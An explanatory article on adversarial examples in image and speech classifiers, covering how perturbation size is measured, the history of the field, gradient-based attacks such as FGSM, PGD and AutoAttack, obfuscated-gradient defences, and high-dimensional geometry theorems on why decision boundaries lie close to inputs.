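# Adversarial examples in continuous-input models: why small perturbations in speech or images can change model behaviour

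## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer, even though the correct answer is the same. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but a small, carefully chosen change to the pixels makes it answer "ostrich", and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Researchers have produced the same effect in speech recognisers, malware detectors and video classifiers. The work on deep networks dates from 2013, and they remain vulnerable after a decade of attempted fixes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes neural networks as still far less robust than human vision.

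Images and sound suit this kind of manipulation because they reach the model as arrays of numbers, which can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

### Images and sounds as lists of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A greyscale pixel is one number, and a colour pixel is three (red, green and blue). Files usually store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software then divides by 255 to give values between 0 and 1. Listed in a fixed order, these values form x. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Models for ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, commonly take 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528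 numbers as input.

Digital sound is also a list of numbers, called samples, which measure a microphone's output at regular intervals. Speech systems usually take 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so ten seconds of speech contain more numbers than an ImageNet photograph. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies a recogniser whose samples are signed 16-bit integers, which range from −32,768 to 32,767. Many recognisers convert the samples into frequencies before passing them to the neural network, but this conversion is also arithmetic, so a change to the samples carries through to the network's input.

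Any such list is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A classifier is a function on that space that computes one score per class (a *logit*). A final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The model outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between any two classes i and j is the surface where their scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x), and crossing it changes which of the two scores higher. An adversarial example is a point that has been moved across the boundary but is still very close to where it started.

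### The definition and its missing condition

Salvatore and colleagues state the definition in the form most of the field now uses. Take an input x whose correct class is c*, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the model gives to class c. The perturbation δ succeeds if

arg max_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires the model's top answer to be wrong. The second requires the size of δ, measured in a stated norm, to be at most the budget ε.

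The formula does not include a third condition, that c* is still the right answer for x + δ. It relies instead on the budget ε, assuming that no change within it would alter what a person would call the image. That assumption is only as reliable as the norm's match to human perception, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance measure matches it perfectly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a firmer argument for very small budgets. An 8-bit file discards every difference below 1/255 of the range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to change when each pixel moves by less than that. For larger budgets, the choice of ε is a judgement. The textbook definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore specifies both the norm and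 the radius, since "robust" has no definite meaning until both are fixed.

### L∞, L2 and what 8/255 amounts to

The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so a limit of ε on it lets every pixel value change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. A limit on it allows many tiny changes or a few big ones.

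The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ size of 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 numbers change by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the pixel range. If every number changes by the full amount, the L2 size is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel pure white has almost the same L2 size, √3 or about 1.73, but its L∞ size is 1, more than thirty times the budget. In larger images, the same L∞ budget allows a larger L2 size because there are more numbers to change. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of vision networks as models of the brain, pairs an L∞ budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5 for 224 × 224 colour images, because 150,528 changes of 3/255 add up to an L2 size of roughly 5.

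A budget can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the input values. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the whole range, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without trouble. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 0.1 on images they had first rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so that value is not directly comparable to 8/255 either.

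### Decibels, and two ways of counting them

Audio researchers tend to report size relative to the speech, as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, who tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, use

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂).

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. An SNR of 35 dB is an amplitude ratio of 10^(35/20), or about 56, so the perturbation has roughly 1.8% of the speech's amplitude. At 40 dB it has 1%, and at 0 dB it is as loud as the speech. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) defines SNR as 10 times the logarithm of a power ratio, which equals 20 times the logarithm of the amplitude ratio because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

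Carlini and Wagner's speech paper also uses decibels, but it compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the recording. Their average of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak was about 2.8% of the speech's peak. This is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB, because speech has brief loud moments and a much lower average level, whereas a perturbation under an L∞ budget tends to stay near its maximum amplitude throughout. For example, if a recording peaks at 1 and has a root-mean-square level of 0.1, and the perturbation is +0.01 or −0.01 at every sample, the peak comparison gives −40 dB but the SNR is only 20 dB. Reading the −40 dB as an SNR of 40 dB would understate the perturbation's relative amplitude by a factor of ten.

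Some papers use other measures. *Dompteur* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, uses *segmental* SNR, which averages the signal-to-noise ratio over short stretches of the recording. *WaveGuard* (2021) lists perturbation budgets in raw 16-bit steps, from 100 in Carlini and Wagner's work to 500 in its own tests, and describes a distortion of 500 as fairly perceptible. That is only 1.5% of full scale, about half the proportion that goes unnoticed in a photograph. Decibel figures from two papers may be based on different formulas, so they can't be compared without checking both.

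### Accuracy under attack, and some vocabulary

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. One standard CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' experiments had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Researchers can't check every point within the budget, so they run several strong searches and count the inputs on which all of them fail. This count is an upper bound on the number of inputs that are truly robust, because a better search might succeed where these failed. The bound can be loose. For example, defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of existing searches from 95% on ordinary networks to 0.5%, but the stronger searches introduced in Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper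 succeeded against it every time.

An *untargeted* attack aims for any wrong output, while a *targeted* attack aims for a wrong output chosen in advance. The difference matters more in speech than in images. Any misclassified photograph is a failure, but a speech recogniser that writes "sentense" for "sentence" has made only a trivial error. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched their chosen phrase exactly. Untargeted attacks on speech need a graded measure, the word error rate (WER), which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words spoken. The WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

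Most perturbations are made for one input. A *universal* perturbation is one pattern that works on many inputs, and *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) reports such patterns for leading image classifiers. *White-box* access means knowing the model's weights, which lets an attacker compute how the model's error changes with each input number and use this to choose the perturbation. Without the weights, an attacker may build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it *transfers*, meaning that it also fools the intended model. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, trains a model on perturbed inputs that are generated against it as it learns.

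### The discovery in 2013

Evasion is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 papers on evading linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that treats deceiving the model as an optimisation problem and solves it using the model's gradients.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who came from computer security, mainly attacked a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and searched for the lowest "malicious" score within a maximum distance from the original file. Against a linear model, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results, five to ten added keywords were nearly always enough to evade detection.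 The group also altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that a linear classifier labelled it a 7, though the altered image only weakly resembled a 7.

Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks at first looked much harder to evade largely because the search for evasive inputs failed. Far from the decision boundary, the network's score was almost flat, so the search had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Evasion became far more successful when they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files.

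Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in their work on image recognition, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for an image and looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce it, and found one for every image and network they tried. They made AlexNet, the leading ImageNet model of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is under two grey levels out of 255.

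That such changes existed at all contradicted a common assumption, that a network which handles an image correctly will also handle its near neighbours. The bigger surprise for the group was that the perturbations were not private to one network. They had expected the exact pattern to be an accident of a particular training run. So they split MNIST into two halves with no images in common, trained a network on each, and perturbed test images against the first. When they enlarged those perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, the second network got 43% of the images wrong. (At the original size, about 0.06, the figure was only 5.9%.)

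They had no settled explanation for how a network could generalise so well and still fail on inputs so close to ones it classified correctly. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered through the input space, somewhat like the rational numbers among the reals, so that random sampling hardly ever finds one even though virtually every test image has one nearby.

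### Why random noise does so little

The same experiment used random noise as a control. Perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel, made for a given network, drove its error to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size left the error between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with roughly 2% on clean images. Even with noise whose standard deviation was 1, as large as the whole pixel range, another MNIST network was correct about half the time on digits that a person could hardly read.

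Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger random noise must be than the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output. If the decision boundary near an input is fairly flat, one direction leads straight to it, and a random step in d dimensions covers only about 1/√d of its length in that direction. Random noise must therefore be about √d times larger, a factor of nearly 400 for ImageNet-sized inputs. If the search for a perturbation is confined to a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m), so searching a random 1% of the dimensions is enough to find a perturbation only ten times larger than the smallest. Measurements on four image networks, with subspaces of 1% to 25% of the dimensions, were within about 10% of this prediction on average.

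Speech shows a similar gap, though it depends on the model. The largest Whisper model in Olivier and Raj's tests had a word error rate of 1.6% on clean recordings and 32.6% under white noise as loud as the speech. An adversarial perturbation 35 dB quieter than the speech, with a fifty-sixth of that noise's amplitude, raised the rate to 45.3%. A recogniser of similar architecture, trained on far less data, did worse under the loud noise (89.1%) than under a 35 dB perturbation (75.9%). Whisper's vast training set gave it considerable resistance to noise but almost none to untargeted adversarial attacks.

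Nearly every input is therefore close to the boundary, but a random step as long as the distance to the boundary almost never reaches it. The flat-boundary calculation explains why random steps fail, but it assumes that the boundary is close. It does not explain why a network that has learned to recognise cats or words has a boundary so close to its inputs, or what is special about the directions that lead there.

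## How many tiny changes add up to a large one

The simplest explanation for such a close boundary is that small changes add up. A model's score depends on thousands of input numbers, so changes too small to matter individually can have a large combined effect when each number moves in the direction that does the most harm.

### The worst step within a budget

Training a classifier means lowering its *loss*, a number L(x) that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The input gradient g lists how fast L changes with each of the d input numbers. For a small enough perturbation δ, the loss changes almost in a straight line, which gives the *first-order* approximation

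L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to +ε, whatever the others do. The largest possible sum therefore comes from maximising each term by itself, with +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, so the worst perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), and it raises the loss by

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

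An L∞ limit applies to each input number separately, so the perturbation that raises the loss most changes a number with a weak effect on the loss by as much as one with a strong effect. An L2 limit applies to all the changes together, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that a perturbation with an Lp norm of ε raises the loss by at most ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

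Suppose a linear model computes a score from the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and each number can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one number can then shift the score by up to 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.000314. If all the shifts have the same sign, they add up to 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.000314 × √3,072, or 0.017. If the image's score is 0.5 and anything above zero means "cat", the worst-case perturbation lowers the score to −0.46, whereas random signs would have to produce a shift 29 times the typical size to reach zero.

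If all the weights are the same size, the ratio between the two totals is √3,072, or about 55, whatever that size and the value of ε. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples a second, it is about 126. In general, for d inputs with weights g, the ratio is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which can't exceed √d and is about 0.8√d for weights drawn from a bell curve.

### The single-step method

Goodfellow and colleagues based their 2014 explanation on this sum. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst step moves its score by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no single change gets bigger. They then applied the same step to deep networks as if they were linear too. Their *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) computes the input gradient g once and adds ε·sign(g) to the image.

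For logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes, the step is exactly the worst possible for its size. At ε = 0.25, it raised one such model's error rate on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks the step only approximates the worst one, but it still caused high error rates. A *maxout* network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces, got 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional version got 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images wrong at ε = 0.1. GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, changed its answer on a photograph when each input value changed by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

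Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had usually blamed extreme non-linearity. Engineers choose components that behave linearly because these make networks easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. When the researchers moved one image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. This is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets found close to almost every input.

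They also tested a strongly non-linear model, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points. FGSM made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The network was also a weak classifier, and they could not train deeper networks of a similar kind to a low error.

Training on random noise doesn't protect a model against adversarial examples, because such noise almost never points in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random changes of up to ε, and FGSM still made them misclassify 86.2% or 90.4% of digits, depending on the type of noise.

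### Larger images and tilted boundaries

The success of FGSM shows that a linear approximation is good enough to find adversarial examples, but not that linearity causes them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that it does not. Their main objection is that ε·m·n, the change in the score, is the wrong quantity to consider on its own. If the weights and pixel values keep the same typical size as an image grows, the change in the score and the score itself both grow with n, so their ratio stays the same.

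They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier with more than fifty times as many inputs was no more fragile.

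They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. The shortest way to change its answer is to turn the right half from black towards white, which does move the image closer to the other class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough for small changes to fool a model. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that when the true rule is also linear, adversarial examples exist if the input is farther from the true boundary than from the model's.

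Tanay and Griffin attribute the closeness of a model's boundary to real images to *boundary tilting*. Real images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which images hardly vary without changing the classification of more than a few, because almost no images lie far enough in that direction to be misclassified. But the tilt brings the boundary much closer to all of them. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of points, but for a point one unit out along the high-variance direction, it cuts the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. They found that weak regularisation, meaning too little penalty on large weights during training, lets a linear classifier tilt in this way to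 fit accidents of its training data.

Tilting also weakens its proponents' own objection about scale. The score w·x grows as fast as the perturbation's effect only if the added inputs carry useful signal. Weight along a direction where images barely vary adds almost nothing to w·x but counts fully toward the effect of the worst-case perturbation. Tilting can therefore be read as explaining where the harmful gradient comes from, which is compatible with the explanation that many small changes add up. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt.

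### How input gradients grow with input size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a different mistake in the ε·m·n argument, which treats the average weight m as fixed when the input grows. Engineers start training from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, since larger weights would make the signal grow uncontrollably from layer to layer. The worst step then moves the score by about ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n, so vulnerability should grow with the square root of the input size. They proved this for a wide class of networks with random weights, then tested whether it still holds after training.

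Simon-Gabriel et al. (2019) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a similar network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size. The sum of the gradient's absolute values grew in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values, so the networks became more vulnerable even though the larger images contained no new information. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way for a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs shrunk to various sizes.

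This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, probably because training pushed the weights down harder in one experiment than in the other. If each pixel of a small image appears k times in a larger one, a linear model can produce the same score by giving each copy 1/k of the original weight. The absolute weights then add up to the same total, and the model is no more fragile than before. Tanay and Griffin used a support vector machine, whose training penalises large weights and so tends towards that solution. A neural network starts with weights that are too large, and ordinary training leaves much of the excess. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results fit this explanation. As they strengthened adversarial training, which penalises large input gradients, vulnerability depended less on image size, and eventually not at all.

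### How straight a network's response is

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the linear explanation works best if a perturbation stays within one region or crosses into others where the network has similar slopes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether perturbations stay within one region. Images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

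A straight line between two inputs can cross hundreds of a network's linear pieces without the slope changing much, so the useful measure is how far the real change falls short of the predicted one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 42 pretrained image networks, each with a linear classifier on top. For every correctly classified image, the study compared the drop in *margin* (the correct class's lead over its nearest rival) that the gradient predicted with the drop that a single step produced. At a small budget (an L2 size of 0.25), the gradient usually overstated the drop. The actual drop was no larger than predicted in 93% of 39,172 cases, though the step never increased the margin.

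Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation more broadly by training many CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and strengths of protection. When they plotted vulnerability against average gradient size, the networks fell almost on a single curve, even though the perturbations came from a many-step search. They limited the change to each pixel to 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one grey level out of 255. At a limit of 8/255, about six times as large, the slope can change more between the original image and the perturbed one.

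### Projected gradient descent

If the slope changes along the way, the natural remedy is to take smaller steps and measure it again after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard search. Under an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the box of allowed inputs, where every number is within ε of its original value.
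2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Return any number that has left the box to the nearest edge. This is the *projection*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Each update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ))), where Π is the projection. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for example, a pixel that starts at 100 can move between 92 and 108. If it is at 107 and the next step raises it to 109, the projection returns it to 108. An L2 version steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the total perturbation whenever its length exceeds the limit.

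A search of this kind could easily get stuck, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the box. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the perturbations leading to them were nearly at right angles to one another. Some pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a purely linear account can't explain. The perturbations also aligned less with that gradient as the budget grew.

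The group conjectured from this clustering that PGD is about as strong as any search that uses only gradients, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all of them. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. They reported a robust accuracy of 47.04% on CIFAR-10, and a stronger set of searches lowered it to 44.04% in 2020. The single-step method is a much weaker test. Carlini and Wagner found that it fails altogether in speech recognition when the aim is to make the model transcribe a chosen sentence.

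### Hidden gradients

All of these searches need a usable gradient, but a network can lack one and still be vulnerable. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in 2013, when their search stalled in a region where the score was flat. Defences that spoil the gradient, deliberately or by accident, make PGD fail but do not remove the adversarial examples.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. Some passed the image through an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Still others repeated a computation so many times that the gradient shrank almost to zero or became extremely large.

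Each problem has a general remedy. If a cleaning operation barely changes the image, the attacker can run it normally but treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. Averaging the gradient over many runs handles randomness, and a change of variables avoids the long chain of computation. With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, within the perturbation limits the defences had stated. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47%.

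Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs, each of which should be impossible if the search is working properly:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps.
- A search without access to gradients beats one that has it.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

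The absence of these five signs does not prove that a defence is sound, although researchers had begun to treat it as proof. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and concluded that the signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more certain. If the correct class leads by 120 points before softmax, that factor is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can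 therefore leave PGD with no direction to follow, even though it never changes the network's answers. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

Croce and Hein replaced the loss with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 10, 8 and 4 give the same ratio, 1/3, as scores of 1,000, 800 and 400. Their search, Auto-PGD, also chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set points, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

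Croce and Hein's test suite, AutoAttack, combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the difference-of-logits ratio, a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and a random search that uses no gradients. They ran it with the same settings on 49 published models with no random component. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD gave an apparent robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy as its loss and 0% with the ratio.

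Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and researchers still use it that way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it because its settings are fixed, it checks for convergence and it runs a variety of searches. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it alongside RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. However, the review *Auto-ART* (2026) calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings.

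### How many steps are enough

In Huang and colleagues' tests, going from 10 PGD steps to 200 raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, so large comparisons of models often use short searches. The results can be badly misleading. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, still classified 60.1% of its images correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost just 2 percentage points. Across the 42 networks, the 10-step result had essentially no correlation with how much a network would lose in the longer search (−0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1).

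The first-order account provided a better predictor, which Huang and colleagues call *drift*. It measures how much further 10 steps lowered the margin than one step did, as a fraction of the drop the gradient predicted. Its correlation with the later loss was 0.811. Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points in the longer search. These included all 11 networks with the most drift, but only five of the 11 with the best 10-step results. A large drift means the slope changes direction within the budget, so extra steps keep doing more damage. Four networks that had received robust training lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, mainly because their margins were much larger than the drop the gradient predicted.

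An attack's loss curve at one perturbation budget can be a poor guide to a network's accuracy at a larger budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify images of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under attack at a budget of 0.1, they had similar average loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

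A mathematical proof can guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes a model's answer, which a search cannot do. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison, the search method AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 93.96% at ε = 0.3, close to the 93.32% minimum guaranteed by a proof. On CIFAR-10 at large budgets, networks with such guarantees were still well behind adversarially trained ones in 2020.

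## How near the decision boundary lies: theorems about data and networks

Many small changes can add up to a large one, but that does not show whether a better classifier could keep its decision boundary farther from its inputs. Two groups of theorems address this question. The first uses the way data are spread through the input space to derive results for every possible classifier. The second gives the distance from a typical input to the boundary for a family of neural networks.

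### Why half of a high-dimensional sphere is close to all of it

Suppose the inputs lie evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip 0.1 wide (about 640 km on Earth) covers 55% of the surface. In many dimensions, the same strip takes in almost everything. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a classical bound for a sphere in n dimensions: the share of the surface within a distance ε of a given hemisphere is at least

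1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 0.1, the points left out make up at most about e^(−15.8) of the sphere, or one in seven million. A distance of 0.1 is small, since two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so almost every point lies within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction one chooses to call north. A step of 0.1 is more than five times the typical height. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest borders, shows that no set covering half the sphere grows less than a hemisphere does when expanded by ε.

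A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one per class. If the region for "cat" covers at most half the sphere, nearly every point in it is within 0.1 of a point with another label. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

### A tiny error rate on two spheres

Real classifiers do not get half of their inputs wrong, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked how close a much smaller set of errors must be. They built a dataset of two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, their theorem puts the average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error at no more than about

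Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

The group trained 60 networks of three designs, including an eight-layer one with 29 million parameters, on between 1,000 and an unlimited number of examples. Where they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the maximum the theorem allows. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Projected gradient descent restricted to the sphere still found mistakes, on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The search found no mistakes in fewer than 100 dimensions.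 The mistakes it did find lay on the sphere itself, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples must be inputs of a kind the data never contain.

The theorem does not constrain a model with no errors, and such models exist for this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues trained a small network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check it exactly. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. Trained on a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid was the wrong length along most of its 500 axes, and adversarial examples existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for the spheres, by linking every pair of points closer than a threshold. Points on the inner sphere all link to one another, while points on the outer sphere stay isolated.

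Unlike points on a sphere, photographs and handwriting vary more in some directions than in others. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. An MNIST classifier could therefore make as many mistakes as today's networks while keeping them five times as far from typical inputs. The researchers placed the distant set along the direction in which digits vary most. Another hypothetical set, placed along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained only 0.01% of them but was just 0.084 away, which is a small-scale example of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

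### The inevitability theorem and its price

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a result for images, which fill a cube (every pixel value between 0 and 1) and not a sphere. They considered a class whose region, as the classifier draws it, covers at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. For an L2 budget ε, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of a different label with probability at least

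1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, that probability is 99.97%, regardless of the number of pixels. But U can be much larger for real data, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose that images of cats occupy a smaller box inside the 3,072-dimensional cube, with sides 99% as long. The box has only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube's volume, so U must be at least 2.5 × 10¹³, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 2.1, which is more than the largest L2 change possible under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (1.74). If the sides are half as long, the guarantee starts at an ε of about 18. Real photographs of cats surely fill far less of the cube than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to match.

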